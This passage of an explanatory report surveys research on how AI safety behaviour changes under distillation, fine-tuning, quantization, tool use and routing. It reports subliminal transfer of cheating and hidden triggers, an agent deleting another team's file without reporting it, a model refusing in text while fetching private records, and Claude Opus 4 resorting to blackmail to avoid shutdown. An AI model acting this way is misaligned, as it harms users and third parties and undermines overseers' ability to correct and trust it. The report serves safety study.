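A student can also have a trait that a test misses. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. Under the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers. The rate was 13.0% with an empty system prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in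 one word, yet mentioned the trained animal in replies to everyday requests. Somebody who asks a distilled model direct questions, under a different system prompt from the one used in training, could easily miss such a trait.

#### Transfer to other base models

The rule that both models must share a base has exceptions. Feng and colleagues transferred a trait between different base models, though only weakly. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also reports much weaker transfer between models than within the same model.

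A related method called phantom transfer passes a preference between different models more easily. The teacher model answers ordinary instructions instead of continuing lists of numbers, and filters remove every answer that refers to the object of its preference. Follow-up work found that faint traces of the preference remain in the text, and that human readers and AI judges can often spot them. Any student model that can understand the text could therefore pick up the preference. This method is probably more relevant than number lists to a company that trains its own model on answers from another developer's model.

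### From owls to cheating at chess

A liking for owls is not a safety problem, but earlier studies had shown that sycophancy and a malicious persona can also transfer. Dubiński and colleagues then tested more complicated traits, including one about breaking rules.

They used a chess environment in which a model plays against a strong program and can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the file that stores the board. They steered a Qwen3.6-27B teacher so that it tried to cheat in every game. They then had it write 100,000 number sequences and trained a fresh copy of the same model on them.

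| | Games with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| Steered teacher | 100% |
| Student trained on its numbers | 58.3% |
| Original model, no further training | 10.9% |
| Students trained on numbers from other teachers | 7.3% at most |

The other teachers were an unsteered copy of the model and copies steered in random directions. Their students cheated no more than the original model, so training on numbers was not enough by itself to cause the cheating. A developer who read all 100,000 sequences would have found nothing about chess or cheating in them.

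In a second experiment, the teacher answered in French if a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. After training on the teacher's numbers, the student answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and to none with male names. The rate was 20.2% for prompts with female names that the teacher had not seen in training. Conditional behaviour like this is harder to detect than a general preference, because the student would get a perfect score on a test set without the trigger.

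Both results rely on training the student on the probabilities that the teacher assigned to its 32 most likely next tokens at each position in a sequence, as well as on the teacher's text. A developer that distils its own model has these probabilities, but a company that collects answers from somebody else's chatbot usually does not. In another of the paper's tasks, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network, students learned the skill only when they were trained on the probabilities.

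Training on text alone was enough to transfer some of a simpler skill. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to count letters, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student model trained on those answers scored 59.8% at counting letters, up from 27.3%, while the teacher scored 95.2%. The student fell short of its teacher in every experiment. The researchers describe their results as proof that such transfer is possible, but they did not measure how often it happens in commercial training. Nobody has shown a refusal habit passing from a large model to a smaller one in this way.

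### Fine-tuning on harmless examples

Customers who adapt a model to their own work face a different risk, because the model already refuses harmful requests and they may weaken that behaviour by accident. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instruction data made Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo more likely to answer harmful requests.

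In the more recent experiments described at the start, Lu and colleagues found such a loss even after training on arithmetic. The loss was smaller in a model whose late pre-training included safety-related text. The company with the study assistant could not add such text itself, because only the developer controls pre-training. It could choose a base model with this protection if developers published which models had it.

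A customer can control how far fine-tuning moves the model. A model fine-tuned with LoRA tends to learn new tasks less well than one that is fully fine-tuned, but also to forget less of what it knew. Another option is to penalise the *KL divergence*, which measures how much the new model's word probabilities differ from the old one's. Narrow training can have side effects on other subjects. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also became misaligned on unrelated subjects. Researchers have been able to use the penalty to confine such bad behaviour to the subject of the training data.

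The same kinds of constraint strengthened subliminal learning in Feng and colleagues' experiments. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the two problems arise from different data. If the company's biology teachers wrote the training examples, no teacher model could pass hidden traits to the new one, and staying close to the original is a sensible precaution. If another AI model wrote them, especially one built on the same base, staying close to the original could strengthen the transfer of hidden traits. The company would then need to know how the model that wrote the examples behaves, as well as what the examples contain.

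In both cases, it should repeat its refusal tests after fine-tuning and include subjects outside biology. Nief and colleagues' results also suggest running the tests under the exact system prompt that students will use. The earlier test of the original model is still useful as a baseline.

### Rounding a model's weights

Quantization involves no new examples, so it should change a model less. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, which takes 14 gigabytes for a model with seven billion weights. With 4 bits per weight, the same model takes about 3.5 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. The simplest method rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step size s:

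w′ = s × round(w / s)

A four-bit weight can take only 16 values. If those values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.337 is rounded to 0.3. No weight within that range changes by more than 0.05, but billions of small errors add up as they pass through the model's layers.

Their effect on refusals should depend on how close the model's decision was. Suppose a model begins its reply to one request with a refusal 99% of the time, and to another 52% of the time. A small disturbance hardly matters for the first request but could lead the model to answer the second in most runs. It could just as well raise the refusal rate for another request from 48% to 53%, so that the model now refuses it in most runs. Quantization may therefore change the outcome of many borderline requests while leaving the over-refusal and harmful compliance rates almost the same. The drift statistic D would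 detect these changes.

The number of bits remaining makes a large difference. Hong and colleagues reported in *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024) that 4-bit models largely kept the trustworthiness of their originals on tests that included toxicity, privacy and fairness, but 3-bit models often lost much of it. Those models are now old, and a toxicity test is only a rough guide to refusals. *The Moving Target* ran its models in 4-bit form, so its results describe what a laptop user would get and might not match the full-precision versions exactly.

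Anyone with an open-weight model can easily check a compressed version against the original by running both on the same prompts and comparing their answers one by one. Customers of a commercial service can't do this if the provider serves a compressed version under the original name.

### Models sold under the same generation name

Commercial developers seldom explain how the cheaper models in a range relate to the expensive ones, so outsiders can only compare how they behave. The security company Gray Swan began publishing such comparisons on 1 December 2026. One of the 17 benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

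Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

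Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. "Flash" is Google's label for its faster and cheaper models, so it would be easy to read these figures as the price of choosing a cheap one. But the two models also belong to different generations. Pairs from the same generation are more informative:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
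| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |

OpenAI's two models, Sol and Astra, behaved almost identically. Jailbreaks seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded in 2.3% of attempts against Sol and 1.4% against Astra. For biological weapons, the rates were 3.3% and 2.9%. Testing only Astra would therefore have given a fair idea of how Sol behaves on these measures.

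The same assumption would have been wrong for Gemini 4, where one model cheated more than twice as often as the other. The tracker's margins of error are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%, Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. If the uncertainty grows with the rate as it does for simple proportions, the 10.6-point gap between Neon and Hydrogen is about two and a half times its standard error, so it probably isn't due to chance alone. The gap could come from differences in size, training or both, and a shared generation name doesn't establish that Google made one model from the other.

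Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, 54.8 points more than Neon. All the Gemini 4 models in the test scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, a spread of 11.5 points, so differences between models of one generation would have to be several times larger than in Gemini 4 to explain that gap alone. A change of generation can also matter, as Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Testing a larger Gemini 3.8 model on the same 25 scenarios would show how much of Flash's cheating it shared with the rest of its generation.

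## Refusals in chat compared with behaviour in tool calls

The same model's safety behaviour can also change when it acts for the user instead of only answering questions. Models act through *tools*, which are functions that the developer's software can run, such as a database search. The developer gives the model a list of tools. To use one, the model makes a *tool call*, a request that gives the tool's name and settings in a fixed format.

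Suppose the company with the study assistant lets it look up student records. When a teacher asks which courses a student takes, the model might write:

`lookup_student_record(student_id="12345", include_private=false)`

The software runs the search and passes the result back to the model, which uses it to answer. If the model had written `true`, the software would have fetched the student's private details as well. A refusal in the text of the reply would not undo the fetch, and a tester who read only the text would miss it.

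### The same requests as chat and as actions

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether models that refuse a request in chat also refuse to carry it out with tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful and half harmless. Each request has a chat version, a version with tools, and a version with tools and added pressure, such as a user who claims to be a senior physician with override access. The harmful prompts therefore cover 384 different requests.

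Twenty fixed rules decide whether a tool call is unsafe, for example because it requests protected data or leaves out a required approval. The rules check the call itself, so no AI judge is involved at this step, and they flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of the harmless runs with tools. The main measure is the share of chat refusals that did not carry over:

divergence = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call / all requests refused in chat

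| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Divergence | Divergence under pressure | Unsafe calls among requests *not* refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% | 14% |

The last column shows how well a chat refusal predicts a model's actions. It follows from the other rates and each model's overall share of unsafe calls without added pressure. Llama was about half as likely to make an unsafe call if it had refused the request in chat. Qwen made unsafe calls for 52% of the requests it had refused and 62% of those it had not, so its refusals barely helped predict its actions.

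Command R did best partly because it seldom calls tools. It called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called a tool for only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. A company that chose Command R for its low divergence might find that it often fails to carry out harmless requests.

Safety instructions in the system prompt reduced divergence in all five models, but by very different proportions. Divergence fell from 25% with a neutral system prompt to 3% with safety instructions in Gemma, and from 63% to 39% in Qwen.

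Sometimes a model refused and acted in the same response. In one run, a user asked Gemma to "quietly pull" a patient's full record without an access request. Gemma replied that it could not do so and that this would violate privacy rules, then asked for the patient's ID. The same response contained a tool call requesting the record of patient 12345, including protected health information. Gemma had made up the ID.

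*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, February 2026) found that commercial models also attempt forbidden tool calls in runs where they refuse the request in text. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its final text in 266 runs, and in 211 of those (79%) it had also attempted a forbidden call. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure was 7%.

Claude also avoided forbidden tool calls much more often than the other five models, mostly because it made fewer calls. With a neutral system prompt, it avoided them in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the others, but it made no tool call at all in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden ones only 11% to 24% of the time. Claude's lead might therefore shrink in a product that needs the model to use tools constantly.

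### Restoring the signal behind refusals

To find out why refusals fail to carry over, Gupta and colleagues measured a signal inside each model. They recorded its activations just before it began to reply to harmful and harmless chat requests, and averaged them for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, r, and the signal for any prompt is how far its activations, x, point that way:

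r = (average for harmful − average for harmless) / length of that difference

signal = x · r

In earlier research, removing such a direction had stopped chat models from refusing. In four of the five models, all but Llama, the signal was significantly weaker when the model had tools than when it was chatting. In all five, a weaker signal also predicted unsafe calls. Given one prompt that led to an unsafe call and one that did not, the first had the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time.

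That correlation does not prove that the weaker signal causes the unsafe calls, so Gupta and colleagues reran tool prompts with the signal set to its value for the matching chat prompt.

| Model | Unsafe calls reversed | Model made a safe call instead | Model made no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 3% | 9% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Command R 7B | 34% | 6% | 29% |
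| Gemma 3 27B | 90% | 3% | 87% |

Restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four models, which suggests that the weaker signal is not the whole cause. It reversed 90% in Gemma, but Gemma had only about 40 unsafe calls, and in nearly all the reversals it made no call. Of the calls that the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe, so the signal seems to influence whether a model acts more than whether it acts safely.

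For the same reason, strengthening the signal further is a crude remedy. In Mistral and Llama, the strength that removed nearly all unsafe tool calls also removed 87% to 90% of the tool calls on harmless requests.

The signal is also an imperfect measure of refusal. When Gupta and colleagues removed it in chat, refusals fell in Command R, Mistral and Llama but rose in Qwen and Gemma. Refusals probably also depend on other internal features, which this experiment did not change. Llama's results are the least certain, because its rate of unsafe calls is 29% in the main comparison but 45% to 61% in the experiments on the signal.

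### Tools that a model can see but need not use

Gupta and colleagues' tool prompts named specific tools and their chat prompts did not, so some of the gap could come from wording. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, dealt with this by keeping each harmful request word for word and changing only the instructions and tools around it. They tested eight open-weight models, and refusals fell in all of them, by between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points. Three of the models show how much the size of the fall varies:

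| Harmful requests refused | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 94.1% | 96.8% | 93.5% |
| Told to act as an agent, but given no tools | 96.3% | 96.9% | 94.0% |
| Given tools, but told to answer in prose | 39.5% | 73.0% | 85.0% |
| Given tools and told to use them | 9.6% | 29.5% | 78.0% |

A buyer who tested these models only in chat would have found almost no difference between them. Telling a model that it was an agent had little effect on refusals. Refusals dropped once the model could see tools that would carry out the request, even though it was instructed to reply in words. When the researchers removed a conflicting instruction to make tool calls, the drop was smaller but still occurred in all eight models.

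Rodríguez and colleagues then looked for where refusal breaks down. A direction in the models' activations, learned from chat, could still separate harmful from harmless requests fairly well when tools were present. But at the same apparent level of harm, the models were less likely to refuse with tools than in chat, which suggests that their threshold for refusing was higher with tools.

This may explain why restoring Gupta and colleagues' signal had so little effect in most models. Tools shifted the models' activations along the harm direction no more than along random directions, so the weaker signal could partly be a side effect of a general change in how the model processes the prompt. In that case, restoring the signal would leave the higher threshold for refusing in place. However, the two studies used different models. Rodríguez and colleagues also scored chat replies with an AI judge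 but scored tool use by checking for particular calls, which may account for some of the gap they found between the two.

The effect is smaller in newer commercial models that use tools only to examine images. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave models harmful questions about pictures, with and without tools for zooming, labelling objects, reading text and running code. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to refuse 20.8% of the time without tools and 25.5% with them, and GPT-5.4's rate rose from 14.6% to 16.8%. These failures were harmful answers, not harmful actions. A zoom tool that returned the original picture unchanged had almost the same effect as a real one, so the tool's output mattered little. Among requests the models had refused without tools, failures became more common with each additional tool call.

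### Refusals that give way later

The benchmark *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent that refuses a request keeps refusing when the user tries again. An AI model plays a user who wants something forbidden, such as sending a confidential report to an outsider. After a refusal, the user may rephrase the request, claim that a manager has approved it, or add urgency. The agent has working tools, and its actions change a simulated workplace. Conversations average 14.7 turns. The score depends mainly on what the agent did, so a cautious reply does not count as safe if the agent sent the report anyway.

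The post-refusal failure rate is the share of conversations with an initial refusal in which the agent later completes the unsafe task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 differ greatly on it:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused at first | 76% | 36% |
| Refused at first, then completed the unsafe task | 6% | 17% |
| Post-refusal failure rate | 8% | 47% |
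| Unsafe completions if the conversation stops after one turn | 0% | 12% |
| Unsafe completions over the full conversation | 4% | 41% |
| Harmless tasks refused | 17% | 30% |

Haiku refused at least once in 36% of conversations, but its refusal lasted in only 19%. For Opus, the figures were 76% and 70%. A tester who stopped at the first refusal would see Opus refuse about twice as often as Haiku, but when the user kept trying, Opus's refusals lasted in nearly four times as many conversations. Haiku also refused more harmless tasks, so it was not simply the more permissive model.

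Both models were less safe when their tools worked. Haiku completed 41% of unsafe tasks in the full version of the test and 30% in a version where actions had no lasting effects. Opus completed 4% and 2%, respectively.

Some of the figures for the safest models can't be right. Opus is reported to have refused and then completed the unsafe task in 6% of conversations, but to have completed it in only 4% overall. The figures for the three GPT-5.6 models have the same problem. If the 4% is correct, at most about 5% of Opus's refusals can have failed later, so correcting the error would make the contrast with Haiku larger. Asif and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary. Opus 4.6 is also from a later generation than Haiku 4.5, so comparing them doesn't show how size alone affects refusals.

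### Training on advice that changed actions

Although chat refusals carry over poorly, an experiment at Anthropic suggests that safety training in chat can still affect a model's actions, depending on what the training teaches. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model working as an agent can reach its goal by doing something clearly wrong. In one, the model reads company emails and learns that an employee is about to shut it down. It also finds evidence that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*.

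Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame gaps in safety training. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of chat without tools, which had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat. The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

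| Extra training | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice data is very different from the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the model takes no action. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to act more often without human approval. The model discusses the trade-offs, declines to name a threshold and suggests involving the people responsible. Yet training on the advice data worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test.

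It also did better on a broader audit of misbehaviour, where training on test-like dilemmas had not helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A near-perfect score can therefore be poor evidence of how a model will behave on other tasks if the developer trained it on cases similar to the test. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) reports that models learned to imitate safe and unsafe teachers about equally easily on the training tasks, but that the safe behaviour was considerably harder to extend to new ones.

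Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught the reasons for good behaviour. In the final step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely below the starting rate, so advice about dilemmas was not enough by itself.

These results don't contradict Gupta and colleagues', because one study measures harm that a user asks for and the other measures harm that a model chooses to reach its goal. A model could learn never to blackmail anyone and still fetch a patient's record for a user who has no right to it. The scenarios are few and fictional, and Kutasov and colleagues ran their experiments mostly on Anthropic's small and mid-sized models.

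Another of their experiments addressed tool use more directly. They took chat exercises in which a user makes a harmful request, added descriptions of tools the model did not need, and made the system prompts more varied. Mixing these exercises into training produced a small but significant improvement on the dilemmas. Since the mere presence of tool descriptions can weaken refusals, it makes sense to include them when training a model to refuse, though the experiment did not separate their effect from that of the new system prompts.

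The evidence is more mixed on training with documents about how an AI should behave. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also substantially reduced such misconduct by training on documents about a model's specification before fine-tuning. But in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a model trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same on realistic chat and agent tests as one trained on documents about misaligned AI. The three projects used different documents, models and tests, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

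Safety training on agent tasks can last through later training for helpfulness. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) used four models and 144 tasks with simulated tools. The models had already had safety training but still behaved unsafely as agents. Further safety training on agent tasks made them safer, and they kept 84% of that improvement after the researchers trained them for helpfulness.

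## Routers that choose a model by cost, speed or input type

In most of the tests so far, the tester knew which model would answer. Many services instead let a router pick the model for each request, usually to save money. Users can see different safety behaviour when the router starts sending requests to different models, even if no model in its pool has changed since it was tested.

### How a router picks a model

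A typical router works in three steps, and some systems add a fourth:

1. It estimates how well each model in the pool would answer the request.
2. It estimates what each answer would cost in money or time.
3. It combines the two estimates into a score and sends the request to the model with the best score.
4. A checker reads the answer and passes the request to a stronger model if the answer looks poor.

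Massa and Cristofanilli (2026), in *Brick*, work through a real case. Their router chooses among three open-weight models, whose answers cost on average 0.14, 0.29 and 3.07 US cents. Small classifiers estimate which of six skills a request needs and how difficult it is. The router then calculates how badly each model's skills match the request and adds a penalty for cost. For a request to work out the evolutionary fitness of a creature in a game, the scores were:

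| Model | Skill mismatch | Cost penalty | Total (lowest wins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.908 | 0.063 | 0.971 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.562 | 0.252 | 0.814 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 0.380 | 0.378 | 0.758 |

The router chose Kimi for this request despite its price. The operator can adjust the balance between quality and cost with one control. The cheapest setting sends every request to Qwen, the middle setting sends 15% to Kimi, and the highest-quality setting sends 69% to Kimi. On 5,504 test questions, the router got 74.1% right at the middle setting, compared with 75.0% for Kimi alone, and cost less than a quarter as much. It got 77.0% right at the highest-quality setting, because the cheaper models solve some questions that Kimi doesn't.

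This calculation does not account for harm. Massa and Cristofanilli count a refusal as a failure, just like a wrong answer. That is reasonable for their test questions, but a router trained on harmful requests with the same scoring would learn to avoid the models that refuse them.

A system with the fourth step is called a cascade. FrugalGPT, for example, tries the cheapest model first and uses a small classifier to predict whether the answer is correct. When Massa and Cristofanilli tested it as one of their comparison systems, it kept the cheapest model's answer about a third of the time.

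A cascade can be less safe than any of its models. Suppose a cheap model complies with 20% of harmful requests and a strong one with 2%, and the checker accepts every full answer but treats a refusal as a poor answer. The 80% of requests that the cheap model refuses then go to the strong model, which complies with 2% of them, or 1.6% of the total. The cascade therefore complies with 21.6% of harmful requests, more than either model alone. If the checker accepted refusals as final, the rate would be 20%.

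### The harmful compliance rate of a pool

When a router picks one model per request, the system's harmful compliance rate is a sum over the models:

H = q₁h₁ + q₂h₂ + … + qₙhₙ

Here, qᵢ is the share of all *harmful* requests that the router sends to model i, and hᵢ is the rate at which that model complies with those requests. Operators can easily use the wrong shares, because they usually know what share of total traffic each model handles but not what share of harmful requests.

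Suppose the same two models share the work as follows:

| | Strong model | Cheap model | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance rate | 2% | 20% | – |
| Share of all traffic | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Share of harmful requests | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests | 8 | 120 | 128 |

The system's true rate of harmful answers is 12.8%. Weighting each model's rate by its share of total traffic gives 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4%, which is too low by more than two fifths.

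Real routers can split harmful requests even more unevenly. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, tested three open-source routers that had learned from people's votes on which of two answers was better. The strong model was GPT-4o and the weak one Mistral-7B. On 50 plainly worded harmful prompts, Mistral complied every time and GPT-4o never did, so the system's rate is simply the share of prompts that go to Mistral:

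| Type of router | Simple sums sent to GPT-4o | Harmful prompts sent to GPT-4o | Implied harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 100% | 4% | 96% |
| BERT classifier | 98% | 8% | 92% |
| Language-model classifier | 100% | 48% | 52% |

The routers sent nearly all the simple arithmetic to the expensive model, although the cheap one could do it equally well. They sent most of the harmful prompts to the model that refused nothing. An operator who saw that GPT-4o handled most of the traffic could easily have assumed that the system was about as safe as GPT-4o.

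Kassem and colleagues suspect the routers' training data is the cause, because nearly all the harmful prompts that went to Mistral closely resembled examples in it. They also found that a request's wording can influence which model a router picks. These rates are close to the worst case because Mistral's compliance rate was 100%, and all the models are now old.

Kassem and colleagues found that Amazon's commercial router for Meta's models sent about 69% of harmful prompts to the larger model. Amazon's router for Anthropic's models sent only 10% of harmful prompts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 64% of simple sums, and sent the rest to a smaller Claude model. They don't report how often either Claude model complied with harmful prompts, so it is unclear whether using the smaller model made the system less safe.

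The formula also implies that a routed system has to be tested through its router. If the company with the study assistant used a router, it would need to send its harmful test requests through that router, at the settings its students will get, and record which model answered each one. It would need to do the same with harmless requests, because the over-refusal rate depends on how the router divides them among the models. If the company later changed the setting to favour cheaper answers, it would have to repeat both tests, even though no model had changed.

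Some routers also vary the safeguards. *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system that can use thirteen kinds of signal, including a request's subject, language and difficulty. The operator combines these signals into rules, and each rule can have its own pool of models and safety checks. For example, a rule for customer support might block personal data, while a rule for programming might not. In such a system, the same model can have a different harmful compliance rate on each route.

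The formula also implies that no mixture of models can be safer than the safest one if each model's rate is the same for every kind of harmful request. In the example, sending everything to the strong model would give a rate of 2%, and any use of the cheap model would raise it. A router can do better only if the models fail on different requests. Suppose all the strong model's failures concern illegal drugs, and the cheap model always refuses requests about drugs. Sending drug requests to the cheap model and all other harmful requests to the strong one would reduce the rate to zero.

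### SCRouter

In *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues present SCRouter, an October 2026 router that tries to exploit such differences. It chooses both a model and a token budget, which limits the length of the reply. To train and test it, they ran all 144 combinations of 12 open-weight models and 12 budgets on each of 38,869 queries.

About half the queries measure utility, meaning whether the answer is correct and useful. The rest measure "security", which here covers more than refusing harmful requests. Only 29% of the security queries are in the categories for harmful requests and cyber risk. Others test whether a model leaks personal data, agrees with a stereotype or follows malicious instructions hidden in its input.

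The models ranked very differently for security and utility. Foundation-Sec-8B, a Cisco model specialised in computer security, came first for security and ninth for utility. Qwen3.5-27B, which is more than three times as large, came ninth for security and fourth for utility. The smaller model in a pool is therefore not always riskier, and a router may be right to send it the harmful requests.

The token budget also affected both utility and security scores. As it grew to about 4,000 tokens, Qwen3-Coder-30B's utility score rose from 10.4% to 79.4%. Its security score peaked at 120 tokens, where its utility score was 40.5%. Zhang and colleagues note that a safe reply to a harmful request is often a short refusal. A safety score measured at one token budget may therefore not hold at another, even if the model's weights stay the same.

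SCRouter scores each combination of model and budget in three steps:

1. A small classifier estimates w, the probability that the request is a security query.
2. Two separate predictors estimate the utility and the security of the reply. Both allow for the chance that the reply reaches its limit unfinished, which usually ruins a useful answer but often leaves a safe one safe.
3. The router combines the two predictions according to w, then subtracts a penalty for cost.

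quality = (1 − w) × utility + w × security

score = (1 − μ) × quality − μ × cost

The operator sets μ, which determines how much quality to give up for a lower price. The following invented example ignores cost (μ = 0) and shows how w changes the choice:

| | Predicted utility | Predicted security | Quality if w = 0.1 | Quality if w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, long reply | 0.8 | 0.6 | **0.78** | 0.62 |
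| Small model, short reply | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.45 | **0.85** |

A request that looks ordinary goes to the large model, and one that looks dangerous goes to the small one.

The study's main measure is oracle gap recovery, averaged over a range of costs. A router that picks at random scores 0%, and an oracle, which always makes the best choice because it already knows every result, scores 100%.

| Oracle gap recovered | All queries | Utility | Security | Security, new sources |
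|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRouter | 60.9% | 52.9% | 72.0% | 47.3% |
| R2-Router, the best earlier router | 48.0% | 49.4% | 39.1% | 0.3% |

Most of SCRouter's lead comes from security. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its two predictors with one, overall recovery fell by 11 points, to 49.9%. An operator who already uses a router therefore has good reason to score safety separately from usefulness.

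The last column shows less encouraging results, from queries in nine datasets that were not used in training. R2-Router did barely better than chance on security, and SCRouter lost about a third of its recovery. SCRouter's classifier recognised 99.6% of security queries from familiar sources but only 74.2% from new ones, so it treated about a quarter of security queries from new sources as ordinary requests. It also misclassified 13% of ordinary queries from new sources as security queries. The benchmark has no harmless requests written to sound dangerous, so the effect of such mistakes on over-refusal is unknown. Zhang and colleagues call SCRouter "not a safety guarantee".

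### Routing compared with one good model

Oracle gap recovery does not show whether a router is better than simply using one good model for everything. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) made that comparison in *False Floors*, using published results from HELM Safety, in which 44 models had each responded to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. A reply counted as harmful if either of two AI judges had labelled it so. Bhatti and Vaddina trained routers to predict from a request's text which model in a pool was least likely to give a harmful reply.

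The result of comparing a router with a single model depends on how the tester picks that model. Suppose model A was safest on the training categories, weapons and drugs, but model B is safest on a new category, fraud. A company choosing in advance would pick A and get A's results on fraud. A tester who looks at the fraud results first can pick B, but that compares the router with a choice based on information the company wouldn't have had.

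Bhatti and Vaddina tested both kinds of choice on categories that the router had not seen in training:

| Harmful replies, new categories | Pool of 2 | Pool of 3 | Pool of 5 | All 44 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, picked with hindsight | 18.7% | 12.8% | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Single model, picked on training data | 23.0% | 19.5% | 16.2% | 11.3% |
| Router | 22.3% | 18.1% | 13.9% | 8.2% |

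The 0.0% arises because, in each group of test categories, at least one of the 44 models gave no harmful replies, and a choice made with hindsight always picks such a model. In the paper's main estimate, hindsight makes the single model's harm rate look 4.5 to 11.3 percentage points lower. The table comes from a separate sample of pools, where the smallest gap is 4.3 points. When the test requests came from familiar categories, the advantage from hindsight was only 0.3 to 3.0 points.

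The router does worse than the hindsight choice at every pool size. It does better than the fair choice by 0.7 to 3.1 points on average, but this overstates the value of choosing a model for each request. The median difference is zero, because in most cases the router sent every request to the same model as the fair choice. Nearly all of the average gain came from cases where the router also used one model for all requests, but a different one from the fair choice.

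When the test requests came from familiar categories, the router beat even the single model picked with hindsight, by 1.5 to 3.6 points. Knowing a request's category helps to predict which model will fail, but only if the router has seen that category before. Routing could therefore benefit a company whose users keep making the same kinds of harmful request, but a company worried about new kinds has much less reason to expect a benefit.

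The size of the hindsight advantage is uncertain. In pools of two, the advantage was about 4 points larger for new categories than for familiar ones, but excluding the copyright requests reduced that difference to about 1 point. With all 44 models, the advantage on new categories was 11.3 points using the combined labels but 1.2 using the GPT judge's labels alone. In pools of two on six other sets of safety results, the advantage was always below 1 point. HELM Safety shows that a badly chosen baseline can reverse the conclusion about a router, but its numbers are not typical.

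Routing may improve safety even less for agents. Bhatti and Vaddina also used results from AgentDojo, a test in which agents encounter malicious instructions while using tools. A perfect router that chose a model before the agent started would have reduced harm by at most about two percentage points, because one model was already nearly perfect.

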